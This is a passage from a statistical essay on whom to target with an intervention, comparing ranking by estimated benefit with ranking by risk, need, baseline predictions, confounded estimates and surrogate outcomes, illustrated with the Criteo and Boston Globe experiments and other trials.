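The choice model, in which a push moves people over a threshold, accounts well for the New York results. Suppose half the students have a 10% chance of filing without reminders and the other half have a 64% chance, which gives the observed average of 37%. A constant push of 0.4 raises these chances by 4.2 and 8.6 points. The average effect is then 6.4 points, as in the experiment, and the students less likely to file receive a third of the total gain. The real population was more varied than these two hypothetical groups.

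Ascarza's results contradict the order that a constant positive push would imply, so the model fits customer retention only if the push varies between customers. Loyal customers may value the offers more, in which case a more generous offer might win over the others. Or the contact may prompt dissatisfied customers to leave, in which case the company should not contact them.

The plan recommendations illustrate the second possibility. They lowered the share of customers who stayed from 94% to 90%, an average push of about −0.55. If every customer got that same push, and each had more than about a 57% chance of staying without it, the customers most likely to leave would be harmed the most. A company that contacted customers in order of their risk of leaving would then reach the most harmed first.

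The model hardly applies to the Kenyan grants, because consumption is an amount and no household has to cross a threshold. The idea of a dominant moderator fits better. Household size raises both consumption without the grant and the effect of the grant, so the two tend to rise together, and ranking the poorest first tends to put households in the wrong order. This idea fits only loosely, though, because predicted gains varied a lot among equally poor households.

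Most of the outcomes that Sharma and Wilder studied are also amounts or scores. For these outcomes, a simpler mechanism may explain why people at higher risk often gained more. A gargle that prevents throat pain can greatly help a patient who would have had severe pain, but it cannot help one who would have had none. More generally, a treatment that cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion helps those at high risk most.

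Job training in the United States helped people about the same amount at every level of risk, so it fits none of these patterns. Black and others similarly found that unemployment claimants' predicted time on unemployment benefits was generally unrelated to how much services helped them. Employment programmes may help people for reasons that have little to do with how badly they would otherwise do, such as whether local employers want the skills taught.

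A better ranking also has to be one that people will use. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

### When helping the worst-off is the aim

In all these comparisons, the better ranking is the one that produces the larger total benefit. An agency whose true target is need can object that this is the wrong standard.

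The objection can take a moderate form, in which gains still matter but count for more when they go to people who are worse off. If $w_i$ is the weight on person $i$'s gain, person $i$ should come before person $j$ when

$$w_i b_i > w_j b_j.$$

This view still requires estimates of benefit, because a gain of zero remains zero whatever its weight. It also lets us ask how large the weights must be for ranking by risk to be the better choice. In New York, the half of students most likely to file gained about two and a half times as much as the other half. The college should therefore prefer the half least likely to file only if it values one extra filing in that half more than about two and a half extra filings in the other.

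Sharma and Wilder made the same calculation for their five trials. They weighted each person in proportion to $e^{\alpha r}$, where $r$ is the person's position in the ranking by risk, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. Someone three-quarters of the way up counts $e^{\alpha/2}$ times as much as someone a quarter of the way up. They report that when ranking by benefit works at all, $\alpha$ must almost always be at least 3, which makes this ratio about 4.5, before ranking by risk is preferable.

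Their detailed results are less uniform. With predictions from real features, ranking by risk did at least as well as ranking by benefit in the trials of grants and throat pain, without any extra weight. In the Tennessee trial, the required ratio was about 12 when they deleted 5% of the data to create confounding, but only about 2 when they deleted 40%. A school district that relied on badly confounded estimates would therefore need only a mild preference for weaker pupils to justify ranking by risk. In the acupuncture trial, the required weight rose and fell irregularly as confounding increased, which suggests that noise affects these thresholds considerably.

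For the Kenyan grants, Haushofer and colleagues used a curve on which each extra unit of consumption is worth less to a household that already has more:

$$W(y) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha y}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $y$ is consumption per person, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more priority to the poor. The same curve can describe an individual's attitude to risk, which makes the size of $\alpha$ easier to picture. A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth $50 to someone with $\alpha = 0$, but only about $33 to someone with $\alpha = 0.015$. Participants in a laboratory study in Nairobi had an average $\alpha$ of about 0.001, which implies a value of about $49.

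A planner choosing between the poorest half and the half with the largest gains would switch to the poorest half only if $\alpha$ were high enough to lower the value of the coin toss to between $36 and $38, depending on the outcome measured. A planner free to choose any households would mix the two groups. Even with $\alpha = 0.015$, between 41% and 64% of the chosen households would be outside the poorest half. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, concludes that ranking by poverty alone is attractive only to a planner with "extremely redistributive" preferences. That conclusion depends on using people's attitudes to risk as a guide to how much a society should favour its poorest members, but someone willing to bet on a coin toss may still think that the poorest have a much stronger claim to aid.

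The stronger form of the objection rejects weights altogether. It holds that people can have a claim to help because of how badly off they are, even if others would gain more. Philosophers would call this view non-consequentialist, since it doesn't judge an allocation only by its results. Sharma and Wilder accept that their analysis doesn't address it and that ranking directly by vulnerability may suit policymakers who hold it. Many official rules seem to reflect this view. The US housing department, for example, requires cities to prioritize the most vulnerable people when allocating housing for homeless people.

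Evidence about benefit can show how many filings a college would lose by taking this position, though it cannot refute the position. In a college with 10,000 students like those in New York and 5,000 reminders to send, starting with the students least likely to file would produce about 200 extra filings. Choosing students by the causal forest's estimates of benefit would produce about 470. A college that puts the least likely filers first on principle should know that it is giving up about 270 filings.

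Even a strict principle of need presumably requires the help to be of some use. A student who has left the college gains little from getting priority for text messages. Athey and colleagues suggest using estimates of benefit to find the people an intervention fails to help, then designing a better one for them. Haushofer and colleagues similarly suggest giving cash to the households that can use it best, while other programmes remove the obstacles that keep the poorest from benefiting.

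Ranking by benefit may also be unjust, even when the benefits are estimated accurately. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults gained less from the grants. Haushofer and colleagues warn that groups who face discrimination may be less able to turn help into income, so giving priority to those who gain most could deepen the inequality that holds those groups back.

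An agency that ranks people by need still has to measure need. Evaluations of the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire for homeless people, suggested that it missed much of some people's vulnerability and led to worse outcomes for some groups. OrgCode, which developed the questionnaire, later announced that cities should stop using it.

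## Why a biased score can rank better than an unbiased estimate

In the New York experiment, ranking people by the baseline prediction did at least as well as ranking them by direct estimates of benefit. A baseline prediction measures the wrong quantity, but it can be much more precise than a randomised trial's estimates of benefit, which are often noisy.

Fernández-Loría and Loría illustrate the difference with an advert meant to get people to book a visit to a car dealership. In their example, one group is twice as interested in buying a car as the other. Without the advert, 20% of the more interested group and 10% of the other group book a visit. The advert raises the first rate by 2 percentage points and the second by 1 point.

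To add a trial to their example, suppose the advertiser recruits 1,000 people from each group and shows the advert to half of them. The estimated effects will put the two groups in the right order only about 62% of the time. The booking rates of the people who did not see the advert will give the right order almost every time, even though they come from half as many people. For the estimated effects to be right 95% of the time, the advertiser would need about 28,000 people from each group.

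### When a precise proxy beats a noisy estimate

In that example the booking rate orders the groups correctly, so only precision matters. Real proxies also get the order partly wrong. Fernández-Loría and Loría use a simple model to work out how much of this error a proxy can have and still rank better than a direct estimate.

Suppose the true benefit has a standard deviation of $1/\lambda$ across people and the proxy has a standard deviation of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 2, the proxy's standard deviation is four times the benefit's. The proxy and the benefit have correlation $\rho$. The estimates of both contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and these errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else.

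Consider the direct estimate $\hat b$ first. Its errors are unrelated to benefit, so its covariance with benefit is simply the variance of benefit, $1/\lambda^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat b, b) = \frac{1/\lambda^2}{(1/\lambda)\sqrt{1/\lambda^2 + 1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1}}.$$

The covariance between the estimated proxy $\hat s$ and benefit is $\rho \times \lambda \times 1/\lambda = \rho$, so

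$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat s, b) = \frac{\rho}{(1/\lambda)\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1}} = \frac{\lambda\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1}}.$$

The denominators are the same, so the estimated proxy tracks benefit better than the direct estimate does whenever

$$\lambda\rho > 1.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the estimated proxy ranks people better than the direct estimate if the proxy's correlation with benefit, $\rho$, exceeds about 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the estimated proxy has a correlation of 0.72 with benefit, compared with 0.45 for the direct estimate. If everything follows a normal distribution, the estimated proxy puts about 75% of pairs in the right order and the direct estimate about 65%.

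The rule depends on giving both estimates the same amount of noise, which is convenient but rarely true. A more general version follows from the same algebra. Let $r_s$ be the correlation between the estimated proxy and the true proxy, and $r_b$ the correlation between the estimated benefit and the true benefit. The proxy tracks benefit better when

$$\rho\, r_s > r_b.$$

A college can learn something about $r_s$ by checking how well the score predicts filing, but it needs a trial to learn $\rho$. A score with a higher overall correlation also may not be better at picking the top few people.

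### Why the direct estimate wins with enough data

A larger sample reduces the noise in both estimates, but it does nothing to bring the proxy closer to benefit. To see where the advantage changes hands, let the noise have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ instead of 1. The correlations become

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat b, b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(\hat s, b) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\lambda^2}}.$$

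As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the direct estimate's correlation rises to 1, while the proxy's rises only to $\rho$. Provided that $\lambda^2\rho > 1$, the proxy is ahead as long as

$$\sigma^2 > \frac{1 - \rho^2}{\lambda^2\rho^2 - 1/\lambda^2}.$$

If $\lambda^2\rho$ is 1 or less, an imperfect proxy never gets ahead, however noisy the data.

With $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the right-hand side is $0.36/2.31 = 0.156$, so the two methods rank equally well when $\sigma$ is about 0.4. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to that level takes about 6.4 times as much data. The next table shows the share of pairs in the right order, again assuming normal distributions.

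| Amount of data | Noise $\sigma$ | Direct estimate | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 75% |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 75% | 78% |
| 16 times | 0.25 | 85% | 79% |
| 100 times | 0.1 | 94% | 79% |

The proxy is already nearly as good as it will ever get in the first row, so it is attractive to an organisation with little data but a poor choice for one that can keep experimenting. Six times the data may be too low an estimate, though, because flexible models that estimate benefit from many features can improve much more slowly than an average does. The proxy would then keep its lead for longer.

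### How bias changes the order of a pair

Another way to understand the advantage is to look at two people at a time. Fernández-Loría and Loría write an estimated score as the sum of the benefit, a bias and random noise:

$$\hat s_i = b_i + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The bias $\alpha_i$ is how far the score would be from person $i$'s benefit even with unlimited data. In the car example, the booking rate of 20% overstates a benefit of 2 percentage points by 18 points, and the rate of 10% overstates a benefit of 1 point by 9 points.

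Suppose person $i$ benefits more than person $j$. The scores put them in the right order if the noise does not outweigh the expected gap between the scores, which is the gap in benefit plus the gap in bias. If the noise in that gap is normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma_\Delta$, the chance of a correct order is

$$P(\hat s_i > \hat s_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(b_i - b_j) + (\alpha_i - \alpha_j)}{\sigma_\Delta}\right),$$

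where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected Kendall coefficient is the average of $2P - 1$ over all pairs, so anything that raises these chances improves the ranking.

The next table uses a 1-point gap in benefit. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points in the small sample and 1 point in a sample four times as large.

| Bias of the person who benefits more, minus bias of the other | Chance of a correct order, small sample | Chance of a correct order, larger sample |
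|---|---|---|
| +3 points | 98% | over 99.9% |
| +1 | 84% | 98% |
| 0 | 69% | 84% |
| −0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| −1 | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 31% | 16% |

A score that overstates everyone's benefit by the same amount, even by 50 points, ranks people exactly as well as an unbiased estimate with the same noise. Bias that grows with benefit widens the gap between two people's expected scores, so noise is less likely to reverse their order. Bias that falls as benefit grows narrows the gap, or reverses the expected order if it falls faster than benefit rises. In that case, more data makes the ranking worse, because it reduces the noise that occasionally put the two people in the correct order.

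The comparison holds only if the noise stays the same. Multiplying an unbiased estimate by ten creates a bias that grows with benefit, but it also makes the noise ten times larger, so the ranking doesn't change. A proxy helps when the gaps between people's scores are large relative to the noise, as the gap in booking rates was.

### Deciding whom to treat without estimating effects

Fernández-Loría and Provost had already found the same tradeoff in *Causal Classification* (2022). They asked when advertisers choose better by targeting likely buyers than by estimating the effects of ads. Outcome models, which predict who is likely to buy, did well in the paper's real advertising application.

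Their analysis gives two reasons why targeting likely buyers might work better. First, estimating an advert's effect requires predicting what people do with it and what they do without it, and the estimate contains the errors of both predictions. For example, if a firm splits a group of similar people evenly between the two conditions, the variance of the estimated effect is about four times that of a purchase rate measured on the whole group. Second, purchases tend to vary much more between people than effects do, so differences in purchases are easier to detect through the noise.

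Fernández-Loría and Provost identify three circumstances that favour predicting the outcome: when outcomes and effects are correlated, when a firm has little data on what people would do under the other condition, and when a different cutoff can correct some of the bias. To illustrate the third, suppose the benefit of an advert just covers its cost for customers with a 10% chance of buying. The firm can then use 10% as its cutoff, even though 10% is a poor estimate of the benefit.

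A firm may therefore be able to target well without having observed how people respond to its advert. This is most plausible when a budget fixes how many people it can target, because the firm then doesn't need to find a cutoff.

### Confounded estimates as scores

Many firms have records of people they treated in the past but did not choose at random. Suppose a shop emailed a discount to customers who had recently looked at its website, and its analysts have no record of those visits. The customers who got the email would have bought more than the rest even without it, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the email's effect. How well such confounded estimates rank people depends on how the exaggeration differs between them.

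If the discount raises purchases by 2 points among occasional customers and by 5 among regular ones, and confounding adds 10 points to both estimates, they become 12 and 15, which is the correct order. If it adds 14 for the regular customers, their estimate is 19 and the order is easier to detect. If it adds only 8, the estimate is 13 and the order survives narrowly. If it adds 6, the regular customers score 11 and fall below the occasional ones. In general, when $b_i > b_j$, the order survives if

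$$b_i - b_j > \alpha_j - \alpha_i,$$

so the gap in benefit must exceed any opposing gap in bias.

The shop knows neither gap, but it may know how it chose whom to email. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) model this choice with an unrecorded tendency to get the treatment. People whose tendency is above a threshold get it and the rest do not. Suppose people with a stronger tendency benefit more and would also have better outcomes without treatment. The bias then depends partly on the difference in average tendency between treated and untreated people. If the tendency is normally distributed, this difference is smallest when half the people are treated, at 1.6 standard deviations. It rises to 1.8 when 85% are treated and 2.5 when 98% are, because the few people left untreated are increasingly unusual.

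If every kind of customer has a more than even chance of getting the email, the kinds with the highest chance have the largest bias. In this model they also have the largest benefit, so the bias helps the ranking. If every kind has a less than even chance, the kinds with the highest chance have the smallest bias, which works against the ranking. When a university counsellor offers mentoring to struggling students, the students who benefit most may be those who would do worse than others without it. In such cases the requirement is reversed, and the order is safe if fewer than half of every kind of student get mentoring. The model also assumes that a feature which makes treatment more likely does not lower the benefit in some other way.

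A confounded estimate has to compete with whatever experiment the firm could afford. Suppose someone's benefit exceeds the cutoff for treatment by $m$, confounding pulls the estimate $d$ points back towards the cutoff, and $\gamma$ is the variance of the confounded estimate divided by the variance of the experimental one. Fernández-Loría and Provost prove that, with normal errors, the confounded estimate is less likely to lead to the wrong decision when

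$$\frac{d}{m} < 1 - \sqrt{\gamma}.$$

If the firm has 100 times as many old records as experimental subjects and variance falls in proportion, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is 0.1. Confounding can then shrink the margin by almost 90% before the experiment becomes the better guide. With four times as many records, it can shrink the margin by half. If confounding pushes the estimate away from the cutoff, $d$ is negative and the old records are the better guide even when there are no more of them than experimental subjects.

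Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this on 7,700 simulated datasets, each with 4,802 people. They trained one model on 4,000 confounded records and another on experimental data, then used each model to treat everyone whose estimated effect was positive. When the experiment also had 4,000 people, the confounded model did at least as well as the experimental one in 22% of datasets if confounding overstated the average effect by half, in 11% if it understated the effect by half, and in about 1% if it cancelled the effect. The confounded model matched or beat the experimental one much more often when the experiment was smaller.

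Experiments can also do harm, because they randomly assign treatment to people whom the existing model might have served better. In the datasets where the choice between the two depended on this loss and confounding distorted the average effect by half in either direction, the typical experiment with 4,000 people made up for the loss only if the firm had about 120,000 other people to make decisions about.

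In these simulations, confounding biased everyone's estimate within a dataset by the same amount, which would not change anyone's expected place in a ranking. The bias did harm only because the decision used a fixed cutoff of zero. Confounding is dangerous for rankings when the bias falls as benefit rises. In Sharma and Wilder's reanalysis of the Tennessee trial, confounding that varied between people erased the advantage of ranking by estimated benefit.

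### The Criteo experiment

The largest test of a baseline prediction against estimated effects uses a corrected version of Criteo's public data, with nearly 14 million users. Criteo randomly assigned 85% of them to an advert. About 4.7% of users visited the advertiser's website, and 0.3% converted, which usually means buying something. The advert raised the visit rate by 1 percentage point and the conversion rate by 0.1 percentage points.

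Fernández-Loría and Loría trained three models on data from 10 million users and tested how well each ranked the remaining users by the advert's effect on conversions. One model estimated that effect directly, another predicted how likely users were to convert without seeing the advert, and a third estimated the advert's effect on visits. They repeated the test with 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results.

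Predicted conversion gave the best ranking, as measured by the area under the Qini curve. It also found the most responsive top tenth of users, although all three models did well at this. The advert's effect in each model's top tenth was about seven times the average effect, so advertising only to that tenth would produce roughly 70% of the extra conversions gained by advertising to everyone. The predicted conversion rates were far too high to be useful as estimates of the effect. The score-range check described earlier also supports the ranking by predicted conversion for 99% of users.

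Even with ten million users, useful information is scarce because few of them convert. In the tenth of the data that *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) analyses, 0.31% of users in the advert group converted, compared with 0.20% of the others. At those rates, the training data contain only about 3,000 conversions outside the advert group. The direct method assigns about −6.7 to each of these, about 1.2 to each conversion in the advert group and zero to everyone else, so that the average equals the effect. A model trained on such values can easily mistake a chance cluster of conversions for a pattern. Predicting conversion also relies on those 3,000 cases, but it does not require subtracting one small conversion rate from another.

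Fernández-Loría and Loría attribute the result to bias that grows with benefit. When they sorted users into fifths by predicted conversion, both the advert's effect and the bias rose from one fifth to the next. The rise in the effect is the informative finding. The bias rose almost automatically, because users were sorted by prediction and the predictions are much larger than the effects.

The ranking task may also have been easier than most. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* reports that when users are split at the median of one feature, the average effects in the two halves differ 12-fold, and for another feature they differ 65-fold. Any reasonable model should find differences that large, which would explain why all three did so well in the top tenth.

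In their 2025 paper, Fernández-Loría and Provost used the same data to test a confounded estimate, with visits as the outcome. To create the confounding, they took the feature that best predicted visits, removed the treated users with the lowest values and the untreated users with the highest, and then hid the feature. This raised the advert's effect in a simple comparison from 1.0 to 4.1 points. A causal forest trained on the 6.3 million confounded records still generally ranked users better than one trained on an experiment with 50,000 people. The forest trained on the experiment did better when only a small fraction of users got the advert, as happens when an advertiser has a small budget. The confounding was also of a favourable kind, because the advert went mainly to likely visitors. If it had gone mainly to unlikely visitors, the bias might have damaged the ranking.

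All of this evidence comes from one company's adverts. The 100 splits reuse the same users, so they show that the result does not depend on a lucky split, but they do not show that it would recur elsewhere. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that the data combine several trials and a handful of arbitrarily chosen adverts. *The Comparison of Methods for Individual Treatment Effect Detection* (2019) explains that Criteo disguised the users' features and sampled users unevenly to protect privacy. As a result, nobody can recover the size of the original effect or check whether interest in the product is the trait that links conversion to the advert's effect.

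Rare outcomes favor the baseline prediction because they make effects hard to estimate and keep nearly everyone below the point where benefit peaks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) uses the same dataset but models visits, leaving conversions for future work because they are so infrequent. Both advantages are smaller at a college where 37% of students already file on time.

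The result could also depend on the method used to estimate effects. Fernández-Loría and Loría tried four other standard methods, and none ranked users better than predicted conversion. Their comparison did not include methods that learn the order of effects directly, such as *Rank-Learner* (2026). Such a method does not need to estimate the size of each effect accurately, but it still has to learn from the same few thousand conversions. Fernández-Loría and Loría accept that with more data, a direct estimate should rank users as well as predicted conversion does, and may rank them better if predicted conversion does not order everyone correctly.

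## Effects on a surrogate outcome as the score

Few users in the Criteo data converted, but more than fifteen times as many visited the website. An advertiser may therefore find it easier to rank users by the advert's effect on visits, as a surrogate for its effect on conversions. Unlike a baseline prediction, this score requires a trial, but the trial can be smaller or shorter than one that measures purchases.

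Researchers in medicine and education use surrogates mainly to save time. Cancer researchers may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours because it would take years to find out whether patients live longer. Economists who study small school classes often look at test scores because the pupils' lifetime earnings won't be known for decades.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

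In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same value of the surrogate $S$, the outcome $Y$ should be unrelated to whether they got the treatment $T$:

$$Y \perp T \mid S,$$

where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, illustrate this with class size. If test scores are a valid surrogate for earnings, pupils with the same score go on to earn the same on average, whether they were in a small class or a large one. Researchers can then multiply the effect of small classes on scores by the extra earnings that go with each point. But small classes also seem to raise earnings through non-cognitive skills that tests don't fully capture, in which case the condition fails.

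Even when a surrogate predicts an outcome very well, a treatment can improve the surrogate and make the outcome worse. This is called the *surrogate paradox*, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known example (Echt et al., 1991). People who have many irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The trial took patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs and randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

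Xu, Mao and colleagues show that a surrogate can correlate highly with the outcome even when a treatment moves the two in opposite directions. In a version of their example, half of all patients are in good general health, which adds 10 units to both the surrogate and the outcome. The treatment adds 1 unit to the surrogate and subtracts 1 unit from the outcome. If random variation has a standard deviation of 1 unit and the trial treats half the patients, the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is 0.94. Nearly all of that correlation comes from general health, so it is almost no evidence about the treatment's effect.

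That example violates Prentice's condition, but the paradox can also occur when the condition holds. Suppose everyone has a surrogate value of 4 without treatment, and treatment lowers it to 0 for half of them and raises it to 9 for the other half. If the outcome is always the square root of the surrogate, Prentice's condition holds. Treatment raises the average surrogate value from 4 to 4.5 but lowers the average outcome from 2 to 1.5.

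### Who gains most is a separate question

Prentice's condition concerns whether a treatment works on average. A school with only a few places in small classes also needs to know which pupils would gain most. The effect on a surrogate may not identify those pupils, even if it correctly shows whether the treatment works and the whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate.

Suppose small classes affect earnings only by raising test scores. A small class raises Finn's score by 10 points and Gita's by 6, but each point adds more to Gita's earnings, perhaps because she is close to the score that a local college requires.

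| Pupil | Gain in test score | Value of each point (thousand dollars a year) | True benefit (thousand dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Gita | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Both pupils gain, so the surrogate is right that small classes help. But it ranks Finn first, although Gita benefits nearly twice as much. If $g_i$ is person $i$'s gain on the surrogate and $v_i$ is the value of each point to them, the true benefit is $v_i g_i$. When $g_i > g_j$ and everything is positive, the surrogate ranks the two correctly only if

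$$\frac{g_i}{g_j} > \frac{v_j}{v_i}.$$

Finn's gain is 1.67 times Gita's, but a point is worth three times as much to Gita as to Finn, so the order is wrong. It would be correct only if a point were worth less than 1.67 times as much to Gita as to Finn.

The order can also be correct when the effect does not pass through the surrogate. Suppose an advert sends some people to a website and others straight to a shop, and visiting the website never leads to a purchase. For people with low, medium and high interest in the product, the advert raises the chance of a visit by 2, 5 and 9 percentage points, and the chance of a purchase in the shop by 0.2, 0.4 and 1 point. Prentice's condition fails because visits do not cause purchases, but ranking people by the effect on visits is still correct because greater interest increases both effects. Fernández-Loría and Loría treat this as a case of their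 latent-factor conditions. They consider a surrogate useful for ranking if its effects vary with the same trait as the benefit, whether or not the surrogate lies on the path from the treatment to the outcome.

### The surrogate index

The problem in Finn and Gita's case is that the school treats every point as equally valuable. Old records may show how much a point is worth to different kinds of pupil. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang propose a four-step method, the *surrogate index*, which combines such records with a new trial to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones.

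1. Find old data that include people's features $X$, their surrogate outcomes $S$ and their long-term outcome $Y$. The data don't need to show who got the treatment.
2. Use the old data to predict the long-term outcome from the surrogates and features, $h(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$.
3. Run the new trial until the surrogates are available, and calculate $h(S_i, X_i)$ for each person in it.
4. Compare the average prediction for treated and untreated people. To rank people, make this comparison separately for each kind of person.

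Suppose old records show that pupils like Finn earn $20 + 0.1s$ thousand dollars a year, where $s$ is their test score, and that pupils like Gita earn $10 + 0.3s$. Both would score 50 in a large class, so the index predicts earnings of 25 for each. In a small class, Finn would score 60 and Gita 56, which raises the predictions to 26 for Finn and 26.8 for Gita. The estimated benefits are therefore 1.0 for Finn and 1.8 for Gita, which correctly ranks Gita first.

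This works only if the records include whatever makes a point worth more to Gita. If the school had to use one value for everyone, say 0.2, it would estimate benefits of 2.0 for Finn and 1.2 for Gita, and rank Finn first again. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), some technology companies use an "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A single positive conversion factor may improve the estimate of an average effect, but it cannot change anyone's place in a ranking.

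Besides random assignment in the trial, the index relies on two assumptions.

- *Surrogacy*: among people in the trial with the same surrogates and features, the long-term outcome is unrelated to the treatment.
- *Comparability*: people with the same surrogates and features have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the old data and in the trial.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that the surrogacy and comparability assumptions both require a stable relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. Surrogacy requires the relationship to be the same for treated and untreated people, and comparability requires it to be the same in both datasets.

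Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose ambitious parents raise both test scores and earnings, and nobody has recorded ambition. A pupil who scores 60 in a large class then tends to have more ambitious parents than one who scores 60 with the help of a small class. The first pupil will probably earn more, so expected earnings at the same score depend on class size. The old records also make a point seem more valuable than it is, because ambitious parents account for part of the link between scores and earnings.

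Several surrogates make the assumption more plausible than one does, because one may capture an effect that another misses. In studies of class size, Athey, Chetty and colleagues suggest adding college attendance and early earnings to test scores. As with confounded estimates, an effect that all the surrogates miss changes the order only if it differs enough between people.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job training and job-search assistance programme that California evaluated with a randomised trial in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, an index based on employment in the first six quarters gave nearly the same effect on average employment over nine years as the trial found. Employment in any single quarter gave a badly biased estimate. Averaging the effects observed so far would have taken more than six years to produce an estimate within the 95% interval of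 the nine-year result.

The index fitted in Riverside also predicted how effects differed across counties, with the largest in Riverside, middling ones in Alameda and San Diego, and a small one in Los Angeles. This ranks four programmes rather than people, and all four aimed to get people into work, where early employment is a natural guide to later employment. Athey, Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether test scores and other childhood measures would work as well for lifetime earnings.

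They also propose a check that researchers can run before the final outcome is known. After three years, for example, researchers can test whether an index based on the first six quarters correctly predicted the effect on employment in the third year. A school could run this check separately for pupils like Finn and pupils like Gita, although each comparison would have less data.

### Discounts at The Boston Globe

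The index was originally a method for estimating average effects. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) extended it to decisions about individuals and tested it on digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, whose publisher partly funded the research. The newspaper wanted to offer discounts to subscribers when this would increase the revenue it earned from them over three years, but it did not want to wait three years to identify them.

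The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. It lowered the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Subscribers who were more likely to cancel had a higher chance of getting the discount. The surrogates were revenue over the next six months and the number of articles each subscriber read in each of 20 sections of the website. Yang and colleagues used older records to predict three-year revenue from these surrogates, then looked for the best rule for offering the discount.

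The resulting rule gave the discount to 21% of subscribers. According to the index, it would raise revenue by $40 per subscriber over three years compared with no discounts (95% interval $10 to $75). The rule often selected subscribers with the highest risk of cancelling, but it selected some with a very low risk even more often. A newspaper that started with the highest-risk subscribers would have missed those low-risk subscribers.

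After 18 months, Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 18-month revenue as the goal and compared three ways of choosing a rule.

- Rules based on the index did better than offering no discounts, as long as the surrogates covered at least two months.
- Rules based only on revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than offering no discounts.
- A rule based on the actual 18-month revenue earned $8 more per subscriber than the index with six months of surrogates, but the 95% interval ran from $24 more to $5 less.

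It makes sense that short-term revenue failed, because a discount for someone who would have stayed anyway costs the newspaper about $15.50, all in the first eight weeks, while the revenue from someone whom the discount keeps may arrive over years. One month of surrogates was also too little for the index, because no subscriber's price had gone back up yet.

Yang and colleagues conclude that they can rule out large losses from using the index. This is generous, because a loss of $24 over 18 months would be substantial next to a projected gain of $40 over three years. The experiment included only 806 discounts, too few to measure the difference precisely.

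A second experiment in July 2019 covered about 95,000 subscribers and tried four discounts, a $20 gift card and a thank-you email. The best rule, again judged by the index, gave nothing to 23% of subscribers, only the email to 25%, and one of the two smallest discounts to nearly everyone else. Its projected gain was $30 per subscriber. Yang and colleagues report a total of $4 million to $5 million for the two experiments, which is the sum of such projections, not revenue the newspaper had already received.

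The newspaper could afford to offer every subscriber a discount, so the experiments tested whether the index identifies the right action for each subscriber, not whether it ranks them correctly. Choosing the right action only requires the estimated benefit to have the right sign. If the newspaper had only 1,000 discounts to give, it would also need the right order. The earlier example from Xu, Mao and colleagues shows that a surrogate can give the right sign for everyone and still reverse the order.

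### When the surrogate beats the outcome itself

In *Doing More with Less* (2024), Huang and Ascarza show that a company can get better long-term results by targeting customers with short-term signals than with the long-term outcome, even when it has already observed that outcome. This is especially likely when the outcome is the total of many repeated actions, such as a customer's purchases over several years. Short-term signals did better in both their simulation and a real application. Their method uses separate models to predict how long a customer will keep buying and how often.

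The explanation is again that the index is more precise. Suppose that among customers with the same features, differences in early behaviour produce a standard deviation of $20 in yearly spending, and later luck adds independent variation with a standard deviation of $40. If an offer affects later spending only through early behaviour, it has the same average effect on the index and on actual spending. But the variance of actual spending is $20^2 + 40^2 = 2{,}000$, five times the index's variance of $20^2 = 400$. A trial that used actual spending would therefore need five times as many customers to rank them as well as a trial that used the index.

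Dean Eckles, one of Yang's co-authors, explains in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre, that drug trials face the same difficulty with mortality. Patients die of many causes, so much of the variation in five-year survival may have nothing to do with the drug. In the Riverside trial, the index reduced the standard error of the nine-year estimate by 35%, even though the nine-year data were available. An ordinary estimate would need a trial about 2.4 times as large to be as precise.

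This advantage depends on surrogacy. If an offer makes customers more loyal in ways that don't show in their first few months, the index leaves out part of the effect along with the noise.

A company's choice of surrogates also matters. A website may record hundreds of short-term measures. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) finds that a regression on all of them that shrinks unreliable coefficients towards zero does better than using only the few that correlate best with the long-term outcome. Each measure is a noisy indicator of the behaviour that matters, and combining them averages out some of the noise. Yang and colleagues add that a measure can predict revenue well without helping to predict how a discount changes revenue.

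### Surrogates when several traits matter

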